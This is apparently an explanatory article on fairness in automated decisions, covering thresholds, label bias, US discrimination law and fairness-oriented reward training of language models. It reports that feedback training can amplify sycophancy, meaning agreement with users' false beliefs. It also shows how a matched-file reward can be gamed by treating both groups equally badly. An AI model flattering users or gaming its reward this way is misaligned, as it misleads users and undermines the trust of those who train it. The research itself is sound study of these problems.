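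With thresholds of 60 and 50, the lender accepts 30% of B's defaulters and 20% of A's. A stricter standard, equalized odds, requires these figures to match as well. No pair of thresholds in the table achieves that, because the scores separate good borrowers from bad ones less well in group B. The lender would have to make worse decisions about A. For instance, it could accept everyone in A who scores above 70, refuse everyone below 40 and toss a coin for the rest. It would then accept 80% of A's good borrowers and 30% of A's defaulters, the same as for B, but nobody in B would benefit from the change.

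Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would keep under each standard. The most profitable rule sets each group's threshold for profit alone. Compared with that rule, a single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and equal selection rates 69.8%. These figures illustrate the trade-off but don't predict a real lender's losses, because the researchers counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan.

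The lender bears this cost, so it has a reason to look for information that better predicts repayment in the group it judges inaccurately. Hardt and colleagues recommend looking for this information first and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer an option.

### Results on real data

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested threshold correction on 21 combinations of model and dataset, using the open-source toolkit Fairlearn. When the aim was equal selection rates, the correction narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had exceeded 20 percentage points. It widened the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap had been under 5 points, though only by 0.1 to 2.2 points.

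Four of the five failures on large gaps involved very small groups. The test data on reoffending, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and a single person can substantially change the rate for a group that small. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the correction worked in 13 of the 14 cases. In the other case, a model of student grades had almost memorised its training records, and the toolkit had chosen the thresholds on those same records. The gap rose from 23.5 points to 36.3. With thresholds chosen on records not used in training, it fell to 0.7, so organisations should set their thresholds on such data.

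A model can also have a good ratio and still predict badly. One loan model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Correction brought the ratio to 0.97 by raising the predicted default rate from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. Part of the increase may come from the toolkit's settings, which gave errors about defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight overall. Narla did not separate the effect of these settings from that of the correction itself.

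Few organisations could act on a change that large. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines software that flags 8% to 25% of students for extra help and concludes that fairness gains are not feasible if they require flagging many more students. When places are limited, accepting more people from one group means accepting fewer from another.

### Borderline cases and overlooked subgroups

Reject option classification changes only the least certain decisions, those with scores near the threshold. *fairmodels* (2021) gives an example with a threshold of 0.6 and a margin of 0.1. The method accepts members of the disadvantaged group who score between 0.5 and 0.6 and rejects members of the advantaged group who score between 0.6 and 0.7.

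That is the same as a threshold of 0.5 for one group and 0.7 for the other, and *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) describes the method as group-specific thresholds. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), researchers have proved that the best rule with equal selection rates or equal true positive rates always uses group-specific thresholds. But if the user simply picks a margin, the correction may close too little of the gap or overshoot.

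Adjusting the threshold for a whole group can't help if the model judges most women well but underrates a subgroup, such as older women in rural areas. *Multiaccuracy* (2018) describes a correction that requires only query access to the model and a fairly small set of labelled cases. An algorithm searches for identifiable subgroups whose predictions are too high or too low on average, shifts those predictions, and repeats the search until it finds no more. Nobody has to name the subgroups in advance, and overall accuracy may improve.

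More accurate scores don't always change decisions. In the worked example, a reliable test would show that about one in six of the 600 rejected applicants from group B is qualified. If nothing in the files shows which ones are qualified, the algorithm will raise all 600 scores to about 17%, which is still below any reasonable threshold.

### Choosing what to equalise

An organisation usually can't equalise every measure, so it has to choose which one to equalise. One attractive property is calibration, which means that a score has the same meaning in every group. For example, about 70% of the people who score 70% should turn out to be qualified, whichever group they belong to. Calibration generally conflicts with equal error rates when the share of people who are qualified, called the base rate, differs between groups.

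The conflict is easiest to see with yes-or-no decisions. Let $b$ be a group's base rate, $v$ the share of accepted people who are qualified, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the share of unqualified people whom the system accepts. Counting people gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 in A and 300 in B are qualified. The system accepts 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of those it accepts in each group are qualified. It therefore accepts 100 of A's 500 unqualified applicants (20%) but only 60 of B's 700 (8.6%). By the formula, two groups with the same $v$ and TPR but different base rates must have different FPRs.

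*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives equal base rates and perfect prediction as two exceptions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) adds that calibration rules out equal average scores across groups when base rates differ.

The choice of fairness measure should depend on who suffers from each kind of mistake. In hiring and lending, the main harm is rejecting qualified people, so equal true positive rates across groups make sense. A fraud check harms innocent people by flagging them, so an agency should compare how often that happens in each group. If a doctor reads the score itself, calibration matters more.

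Wrong labels can make this conflict appear where none exists. In the worked example, half of each group is qualified, but the employer's records show base rates of 50% for A and 40% for B. The employer could then cite a correct theorem to defend a gap that its managers created.

### Correcting decisions when the labels are wrong

The equal opportunity gap in the worked example is already zero when measured against the managers' labels, so the method of Hardt and colleagues would change nothing. The employer can instead equalise selection rates by taking 100 more people from B. The result depends on how well the model ranks the people it rejected.

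| | Before | After, if scores say nothing about who was wrongly rejected | After, if those people rank highest among B's rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from B | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified people among them | 400 | about 417 | 500 |
| B's true positive rate | 80% | about 83% | 100% |

In the middle column, the employer chooses blindly from 600 people of whom 100 are qualified, so only about 17 of the extra 100 will be qualified. The last column applies if the managers simply held B to a higher standard, because the people they wrongly rejected would then score just below the threshold. An audit of selection rates would pass either result, with an impact ratio of 1.00. Before lowering the threshold, the employer could test some of the highest-scoring people rejected from B to find out which column is closer to the truth.

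Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain conditions, requiring equal opportunity leads to the best possible classifier even if the developer measures equal opportunity on the biased labels.

Take 750 people from A and 250 from B. The best possible rule accepts half of each group and is wrong about 10% of the people in each. A's labels are correct, but someone has marked 60% of B's qualified people, picked at random, as unqualified. The developer sees only the recorded labels:

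| Rule | Disagreements with the recorded labels | Recorded equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible rule | 160 | 0 |
| Best rule for A, reject everyone in B | 125 | 90 points |
| Reject everyone | 425 | 0 |

Ordinary training produces a rule that rejects everyone in B, because that rule disagrees with the fewest labels. Requiring a gap of zero between the two groups' recorded true positive rates excludes that rule. Of the rules that meet the requirement, the best possible rule disagrees with the fewest labels. It meets the requirement because random mislabelling removes the same proportion of positive labels from the people it accepts as from those it rejects, so its recorded true positive rate for B stays at 90%, the same as for A.

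Let $r$ be B's share of the population, $\eta$ the error rate of the best rule and $\nu$ the share of B's qualified people who are mislabelled. When mislabelling is the only fault in the data, the method works if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\,[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta] > 0$$

The condition requires group A to be large enough and predictable enough that treating it as badly as B would substantially reduce accuracy. It holds for any $\nu$ below 1 if B makes up no more than a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time.

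Blum and Stangl apply the requirement during training, but setting a separate threshold for each group would have the same effect in this example. Ideally, a model trained on the biased labels would give people in group A a score of 90% if the best rule accepts them and 10% if it rejects them. In group B, the scores would be 36% and 4%. Thresholds of 50% for A and 20% for B would recover the best rule.

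The proof assumes unlimited data and two groups that are equally qualified and equally predictable. If the groups really differ, the best rule may not satisfy the fairness requirement. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate classifier of the chosen type is itself fair and robust.

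The assumption most likely to fail is that the mislabelling is unrelated to applicants' other characteristics. Suppose the managers in the worked example turned down qualified members of B who had career breaks. A model with data on career breaks will reproduce this pattern exactly and show no recorded gap, so the requirement won't change its decisions. Real prejudice often follows patterns like this, so the theorem can't replace an independent check of the labels.

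Whether a fairness standard works also depends on how the data are biased. Equalized odds fails under label bias, because accepting a qualified person who is wrongly labeled unqualified counts as an error. Equal selection rates fail if qualified members of B are missing from the data. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but half of B's qualified members are missing. A rule that makes no errors would then accept half of A but only a third of the people who remain in B.

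### The legal objection

In the United States, an organisation that sets different thresholds by race or sex may be committing illegal disparate treatment. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) keeps one threshold for everyone for this reason. The objection is strongest in employment, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, prohibits employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex. An AI model's screening score looks very much like such a test, but a court would have to decide whether it counts as one.

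An employer's good intentions are a limited defence against a discrimination claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Court held that an employer may take race-conscious action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. King and Wang (2024) argue that the law against reverse discrimination has made well-meaning employers reluctant to adopt practices that might bring in more minority staff.

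The case law reflects a disagreement about the purpose of discrimination law. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes two principles. Under anti-classification, any difference in treatment based on a protected trait is discriminatory. Under anti-subordination, the law should break down hierarchies between groups, even if this requires decision-makers to take group membership into account. American courts have moved towards anti-classification. According to *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), an algorithm that deliberately favours a disadvantaged group is probably illegal in the United States after the rulings against affirmative action in university admissions, but may be easier to justify in the European Union.

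One reply is that a single threshold may treat equally qualified people differently. In the mislabelling example, members of B with a score of 36% were as likely to be qualified as members of A with a score of 90%. This is a good argument where someone has shown that the labels are wrong, but the ban on adjusting test scores may apply even then. Hardt and colleagues defend their method differently, arguing that it moves the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision-maker, though they concede that in some situations it amounts to a sort of affirmative action.

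A more cautious response is to use group data only while choosing a model, and then apply that model, with one threshold, to everyone.

### Finding an equally accurate, less discriminatory model

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about many individuals, so one may have a smaller gap between groups. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains that under disparate-impact law, a rejected applicant can use the model with the smaller gap to rebut a company's argument that its business needs justify the larger one.

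Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, measured how much a deliberate search can reduce the gap. If a person has probability $p$ of being qualified, reversing the model's decision reduces the expected number of correct decisions by $|2p-1|$. That is 0.04 for someone at 52% and 0.80 for someone at 90%. The search therefore reverses the closest calls first and stops when it has removed the gap or reached a limit on lost accuracy.

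On German credit data and a set of health records, this eliminated the gap in selection rates and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On income data, eliminating the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Models picked at random from those of similar accuracy had much larger gaps. Drawing 40 of them at random and keeping the fairest would cut the gap in the German data by 46% if the company tolerated a two-point loss of accuracy, but this did little for the health data unless the researchers considered only linear models.

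The larger reductions are a best case because Dai and colleagues searched every possible set of decisions, including some that no ordinary training method would produce. Their search also reverses the least certain acceptances in one group and the least certain rejections in the other, which again amounts to a separate threshold for each group. Random sampling can avoid using group data until the final comparison, but it is less effective. Dai and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about how far developers may use protected traits to reduce disparities.

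Outside investigators have much less information. *Access Denied* (2025) reports that when the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm in 2021, the Institute had only counts of right and wrong decisions by gender. An investigator can use such counts to detect a gap between genders, but not to find a better model.

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a claimant to show that a less discriminatory model exists without building it. The claimant trains a series of small models that give different weight to fairness and plots each one's prediction error against its fairness gap. The claimant then uses a formula to extrapolate the curve of best achievable combinations of error and gap for a model as large as the disputed one. If the disputed model is clearly worse than the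 curve, a less discriminatory alternative probably exists.

The formula has seven constants, so seven small models could be enough, though more would be better. The claimant also needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the company's model and its training set. Cen and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, with 10,000 cases and 20 inputs. The curve fitted well, but several different sets of constants fitted about equally well, and a defendant's expert would surely point this out.

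*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a formal statistical test of whether an alternative exists, and the test accounts for regulators' limited data.

A claimant who produces an alternative must also show that it would work on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues point out that anyone can devise a rule that looks perfect on existing records. For example, a rule could accept exactly the people marked as qualified in the company's development data, then accept everyone who applied later. It would be perfectly accurate on the first group and show no disparity on the second, but it would be useless. They therefore argue that courts should ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform well in future. Finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable, but they found that generating random variants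 of a model sometimes reduced disparity on new data without worsening the model's performance.

These searches usually take the recorded labels as correct. Laufer and colleagues deliberately leave out challenges a claimant might make to the data or the choice of label. In the worked example, if a model selected all 500 qualified people from each group, its selections would differ from the managers' judgments for 100 of the 2,000 applicants. Its measured accuracy would therefore be 95%, compared with 100% for the biased model, and the employer could reject it as less accurate.

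## Retraining a language model to decide more fairly

Changing a threshold works only on a system that produces a score. A language model that screens applicants often produces a written answer instead, so an organisation that wants different decisions usually has to change the prompt or train the model further. Further training can use a reward that favours fairer answers, but someone has to define what counts as fairer, and the model learns any mistakes in that definition.

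### The three steps of feedback training

Feedback training usually starts with people, or another AI model, comparing two answers to the same prompt and choosing the better one. For a résumé screener, one answer might recommend an interview and the other a rejection.

The developer then trains a reward model to predict these choices. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If $r(x,a)$ is the score for answer $a$ to file $x$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers $a$ to another answer $a'$ is

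$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } a') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,a)-r(x,a')]}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that raters made.

In the last step, the developer trains the language model to give answers that score well, while keeping it close to its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,a)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

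Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty protects the abilities the model already has, but a large $\beta$ also preserves its existing biases.

A developer can try to make the result fairer by choosing different raters, constraining the reward model, or replacing it with a formula that measures unequal treatment directly.

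### How a small preference grows

If training works perfectly, the final probabilities follow an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{\sum_{b} \pi_0(b \mid x)\, e^{r(x,b)/\beta}}$$

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend an interview or a rejection for a borderline applicant, and the reward model scores "interview" 0.2 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference corresponds to raters choosing "interview" 55% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds by $e^{0.2/0.1} = e^2$, which turns even odds into about 7.4 to 1 in favor of an interview.

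| β | Odds of "interview" after training | Probability of "interview" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

With β at 1, the model recommends an interview as often as the raters would. Lower values exaggerate the raters' preference. If raters slightly favoured "interview" for the male version of this file and had no preference for the female version, a gap of 5 percentage points among raters would become a gap of 38 points in the model's decisions.

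Close calls change the most. If the probability of an interview starts at 1%, the same reward raises it only to about 7%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to study why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make models more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs. They prove that training makes an unwanted behaviour more common exactly when answers that show it tend to have higher values of exp(reward/β) under the starting model. Real training only approximates the formula, so they also ran an experiment. For each prompt, they checked whether a reward model scored agreeing answers above correct ones. They had a language model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward model scored agreeing answers higher,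 and less common on the others. They did not study bias between groups, but the proof covers any measurable behaviour.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The penalty is just large enough to keep training from making the behaviour more common. In the interview example, it would be 0.2 points. This correction is harder to apply to discrimination. A program can often tell from one answer that the model has agreed with a false statement, but it can't tell from a single rejection whether the applicant's sex affected the decision.

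### Constraining the reward model

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, put the fairness requirement on the reward model. Their method, FARO, needs comparisons sorted by demographic group. For each group $g$, it calculates the average probability that the reward model assigns to the answer the rater actually chose:

$$q_g = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\Pr(\text{chosen answer preferred}) \mid G = g\,]$$

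Training must keep the difference between any two groups' values of $q$ within a set tolerance. If the reward model gave the chosen answers an average probability of 0.80 for men and 0.65 for women, the method would add a penalty to the training objective and increase that penalty until the gap was within the tolerance. Other versions compare groups separately for right and wrong predictions, as equalized odds does, or among people who share a trait that may legitimately matter, such as age.

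In predicting employment from census records, the basic version reduced the gap between groups from 3.7 points to 0.7 with about the same accuracy. Adjusting an ordinary model's decisions afterwards reduced it only to 2.6 points. The margins of error on these gaps are wide, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain.

The researchers also trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of human comparisons grouped by social and demographic traits, and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Many BBQ questions don't give enough information to be answered, so the right choice is to say so. The table gives the bias score on those questions. A score of 0 means no lean towards stereotypes.

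| Language model | Original | Basic version | Equalized odds | Groups compared within a permitted trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Accuracy on these questions fell by at most 1.3 points and sometimes rose. The bias scores are encouraging, but the researchers compared their reward models with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same data without the constraint. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra training. The researchers also had the reward models choose the answers directly, so the scores don't show how a language model trained on those rewards would decide.

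Choi and colleagues offer a proof that training with a fairer reward produces a language model at least as fair as ordinary reward training would, apart from a small error. The proof assumes that a smaller gap in the reward always produces a smaller gap in the decisions, which can fail if the starting model is biased. If that model accepts 60% of men and 50% of equally qualified women, a reward that scores acceptance and rejection equally for everyone leaves both rates unchanged. A reward that favours accepting women by 0.04 points would raise their rate to about 60% with $\beta = 0.1$. An even-handed reward can therefore keep training from adding bias, but removing an existing bias requires a reward that favours the disadvantaged group.

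FARO assumes that the raters' choices and the group labels are correct. In the worked example, a reward model that learned the managers' judgements perfectly would assign a probability near 1 to the recorded choice in both groups. The values of $q$ would be equal and satisfy the constraint, even though the managers had wrongly rejected 100 people from group B. The constraint helps when the reward model predicts one group's comparisons less well than another's, but it can't detect a prejudice that the raters share.

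### Scoring the reasoning instead of retraining

An organisation can also use a reward model without retraining the model that makes the decisions. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, have a language model reason through each case 32 times. A small reward model scores every step for fairness, and the average over the steps becomes the score of the whole chain of reasoning. The final decision is a vote in which chain $k$, with score $r_k$, has weight

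$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

This is the same kind of reweighting as in feedback training, with the temperature $\tau$ in place of β. In one of the researchers' examples, a chain that described a defendant's race as a neutral factor and predicted a low risk of reoffending scored 0.931, while another that cited race as a reason to predict a high risk scored 0.699. At their usual temperature of 0.2, the first chain counts about 3.2 times as much as the second. In a vote between 20 chains like the second and 12 like the first, the low-risk prediction would win.

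To train the reward model, the researchers generated 255,000 reasoning steps on BBQ questions and had GPT-4o-mini mark each one as biased or unbiased. They then applied the reward model to other tasks without further training. On records of American defendants, the gap in false-positive rates between African American and white defendants fell by 25% to 75% with no loss of accuracy. Gender gaps in guessing people's occupations from their biographies narrowed by more than 20%, and some gaps in moderating online comments narrowed by up to 40%. Telling the model to avoid bias also reduced some gaps, but made it much less accurate.

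The results were less consistent for Mistral 7B, which is from a different family than the models that produced the training data. The overall gap in error rates on the defendants' records shrank, but the gap in true positive rates was wider than under a simple majority vote.

This method depends on GPT-4o-mini's judgment of which steps are biased. Three of the researchers labelled samples of the steps, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 75% of the time, compared with 88% agreement among the researchers. The 75% overstates how well GPT-4o-mini's judgment matched theirs, because it marked 79% of all steps as unbiased, and two labellers who both say "unbiased" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). By this measure, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.23 with the researchers, who averaged 0.61 with each other.

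GPT-4o-mini tended to flag any mention of a group, even a harmless one, and the reward model learned to do the same. One chain mentioned a stereotype about African Americans but based its low-risk prediction on other facts. It scored 0.744, while a chain that used race to predict a high risk scored 0.745. Averaging scores over steps makes this worse, since a few harmless steps can offset a decisive biased one.

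Hall and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less likely to catch bias that appears only in statistical patterns. This is a serious weakness for hiring, where audits have found models whose decisions change with an applicant's race or gender, even though they never mention either. If all 32 chains leave out the real reason, reweighting them can't help much. The method seems most useful against openly stereotyped reasoning, some of which an organisation could prevent by leaving race out of the file.

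### Rewarding answers that avoid stereotypes

Some developers calculate the reward with a formula instead of relying on human comparisons. In *REFINE-LM* (2024), Qureshi, Es-Sebbani and colleagues reward a language model for showing no preference when a question gives no reason for one. For example, the model reads that John got off a flight to visit Mary and has to fill in who "was a senator", though nothing in the text indicates the answer.

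A model might choose John because his name comes first, or because it gives John a high probability whatever the question. To separate stereotypes from these habits, the researchers also swap the order of the names and ask who "was never a senator". For each person $i$, let $S_i$ be the average probability of that person's name over both orders for the original question, and $\bar{S}_i$ the same average for the negated one. The stereotype score and the reward are

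$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_1 - \bar{S}_1) - (S_2 - \bar{S}_2)\big], \qquad \text{reward} = -|C|$$

Suppose the model gives John 70% for "was a senator" and 40% for "was never a senator", and gives Mary 20% and 50%. Then $C = \tfrac{1}{2}[0.3-(-0.3)] = 0.3$, and the reward is −0.3. The highest possible reward is 0.

The researchers leave the language model unchanged and train a small extra layer that adjusts the probabilities of its eight or ten most likely next words. On gender questions, this reduced the average strength of bias from 0.287 to 0.032 in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and from 0.119 to 0.037 in Mistral 7B. It also reduced bias by ethnicity, religion and nationality, but each type of bias needed its own layer.

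This reward doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. A layer that gave every name the same probability would earn a perfect score, so the researchers had to check separately that the models could still answer ordinary reading questions. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 ranked the right answer first 57% of the time with or without the layer. But the share of questions with the right answer among its top five fell from 94% to 76%, so the layer removed some useful information.

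REFINE-LM depends on its list of questions and its definition of a stereotype. It needs no past decisions, so prejudiced managers can't distort the reward, but it has no effect on a stereotype missing from the list unless the training carries over. The evidence is also weak for decisions about real applicants. A résumé contains information that should affect the answer, so a model that has learned not to guess between John and Mary may still weigh two careers unfairly.

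### Rewarding measured results

In *Foundation Models at Work*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) reward a model for the effects of its answers. Their system, AutoRefine, rewrites job advertisements so that a recommendation program will match them with a more diverse set of candidates. In one case, it changed "maniacally focused on" to "dedicated to".

For each rewritten advertisement, a stand-in for a hiring platform's recommendation program finds the candidates whose profiles are most similar to the text. The reward is higher when these candidates' mix of genders and locations is closer to a target. The researchers used this reward to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to choose different words. They tested it on posts from the Hacker News website, a public collection of biographies and data from a commercial hiring platform.

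The table compares the diversity score, which was the basis of the reward, with impact ratios by gender. A diversity score closer to 0 is better. The impact ratios are averages over many advertisements, so the ratios for men and women can both be below 1.

| Data | Diversity score, before → after | Women's impact ratio | Men's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | −23.5 → −20.2 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.76 → 0.78 |
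| Biographies | −6.1 → −5.9 | 0.70 → 0.55 | 0.89 → 0.97 |
| Hiring platform | −21.0 → −22.7 | 0.62 → 0.67 | 0.63 → 0.59 |

These results don't support using the diversity score as a substitute for the impact ratio. On the biographies, the diversity score improved slightly while women's impact ratio fell well below four fifths. On the hiring platform, the diversity score got worse while women's impact ratio rose, though the rise was small enough that it could be due to chance. Even the clear gain on Hacker News is partly unrelated to the reward, since GPT-2 without any method for reducing bias improved the diversity score by 7%, compared with 14% for AutoRefine.

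AutoRefine assumes that the recommendation program and the target are sound. If the program links certain words with women because of stereotypes, the model can earn its reward by filling advertisements with those words. If the target is copied from a workforce that already excludes a group, the model earns the highest reward by reproducing that exclusion. No real person applied for or got a job in these experiments, so they did not measure how applicants would react to the new wording. Learning from the outcomes of real decisions would avoid the simulated match, but it runs into the problem of selective labels.

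### Rewarding the same answer to matched files

A matched-input test can provide a reward as well as an audit result. The developer gives the model both versions of a file, $x$ and $x'$, and subtracts a penalty when the answers differ:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,c(x) + c(x')\,] - \lambda\, d(x,x')$$

Here $c$ is 1 if an answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, $d$ is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

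Suppose there are 100 such pairs, each with a male and a female version of the same file, and half of the applicants are qualified. The table shows the average reward for four possible models with $\lambda = 1$.

| Model | Accuracy | Pairs with different answers | Penalty only | Accuracy minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the female version of 10 qualified applicants, otherwise right | 95% | 10% | −0.10 | 0.85 |
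| Rejects both versions of those 10, otherwise right | 90% | 0% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Accepts everyone | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |

Without the accuracy term, a model that accepts everyone or rejects everyone gets a perfect score. Adding the term gives the highest reward to a model that is always right, but a real model may not be able to reach that accuracy. If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, the second model gets a higher reward than the first, although it makes twice as many mistakes and helps none of the women. Training can then raise the reward by treating the men as badly as the women. If $\lambda$ is above 4.5, even a model that accepts everyone gets a higher reward than the first model.

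The accuracy term also brings back the problem of wrong labels. In the worked example, suppose the 100 wrongly rejected members of group B all had career breaks, and the managers accepted 60 equally qualified members of group A with similar breaks. The altered version of a file has no recorded decision, so assume the developer gives it the same label as the original. Applicants with career breaks then have 100 rejection labels and 60 acceptance labels. If the two groups differ only in the altered signs, a model that must treat both versions alike gets the most reward by rejecting all 160 applicants. This removes the difference in treatment by rejecting 60 qualified members of group A whom the managers had accepted.

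If other details still reveal which group a file originally came from, the model can get an even higher reward by accepting both versions of the 60 files from A and rejecting both versions of the 100 from B. It then matches every label and treats both versions of each file alike, but still rejects the same people. This is a realistic risk, because Isley and colleagues could still guess applicants' gender fairly well after removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs.

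### Matched files in practice

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a reward of this kind. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in gender (female or male) or race (Black or white), and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. They trained only on pairs where it should not. Since the model wrote free text, they used a reward model's score instead of the accuracy term.

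They started from a standard algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several answers to one prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. GRPO never compares answers to one version of a prompt with answers to the other version.

The average scores for the male and female prompts are hard to compare because Bradley–Terry training depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a female prompt would change none of the reward model's predictions, so a gap between the two averages may mean nothing. The reward model even scored identical answers higher when the prompt described someone white or male.

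Their best method scores both sets of answers under the same prompt. Let $a$ be an answer to the female prompt $x$, let $a'$ be an answer to the male prompt $x'$, and let $s$ be a program that swaps gendered words such as "he" and "she". Training tries to reduce

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,a)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,s(a'))]\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',a')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',s(a))]\Big)^2$$

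The first part rewords the answers written for men to suit a woman, then compares their average score under the female prompt with that of the answers written for women. If the reworded answers average 5.6 and the answers written for women average 5.0, this part adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6^2 = 0.18$. Any bonus that the reward model gives to every answer under one prompt cancels out.

The researchers began with a small model prepared using only conversations that never mentioned people. It treated the groups alike but was unhelpful, like the model in the table that accepts everyone. Ordinary reward training made it more helpful but also more biased. After 1,000 training steps, it had the largest gap in yes-or-no decisions of all the versions they trained, and the lowest ratings for treating people alike in written answers.

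The matched rewards slowed the growth of bias while keeping most of the gain in helpfulness. A panel of three other language models rated the written answers, and the version that scored both sets of answers under the same prompt got the highest ratings. But every version ended up treating the groups less equally than the starting model had.

The best choice of reward also depended on the task. A stricter alternative penalised any difference in the model's next-word probabilities between the two prompts. The model trained with it did well on yes-or-no decisions but much worse on written answers, where it inserted short demographic phrases and the two responses became less alike as they got longer. An employer that needs only "interview" or "reject" might prefer the stricter version, but one that also shows managers the written assessment should test the assessments too.

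This approach relies on the reward model to judge quality and on the researchers to decide when group membership is relevant. If the reward model gives high scores to bad advice, both groups can get the same bad advice. If it favours different kinds of answer for different groups, the main reward pushes the answers apart while the matched term pushes them together, and the outcome depends on how the developer weights the two.

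## What feedback training has done to biased decisions

AI companies have used human feedback for several years to make language models more helpful and less offensive. After this training, OpenAI's models described African Americans more favourably when a prompt named the group, but their prejudice against African American dialect barely changed. In hiring tests, many recent models slightly favour women and Black applicants, and on average mark down disabled applicants.

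### Race named and race implied

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. It compared prompts that named African Americans with prompts that only quoted someone speaking African American Language, a dialect also called African American English.

The method adapts an older experiment in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American Language, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", which became "I am so happy" in the translation. They put each version into a prompt that asked what kind of person would say this, and recorded the probability that the model gave to adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent". The association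 between an adjective $t$ and the dialect is

$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\Pr(t \mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in African American Language})}{\Pr(t \mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in standard English})}$$

A positive value means the model links the adjective more closely with speakers of the dialect. Since the two versions have the same meaning and neither mentions race, the difference must come from the dialect. A second set of tweets, whose meanings did not match, gave similar results.

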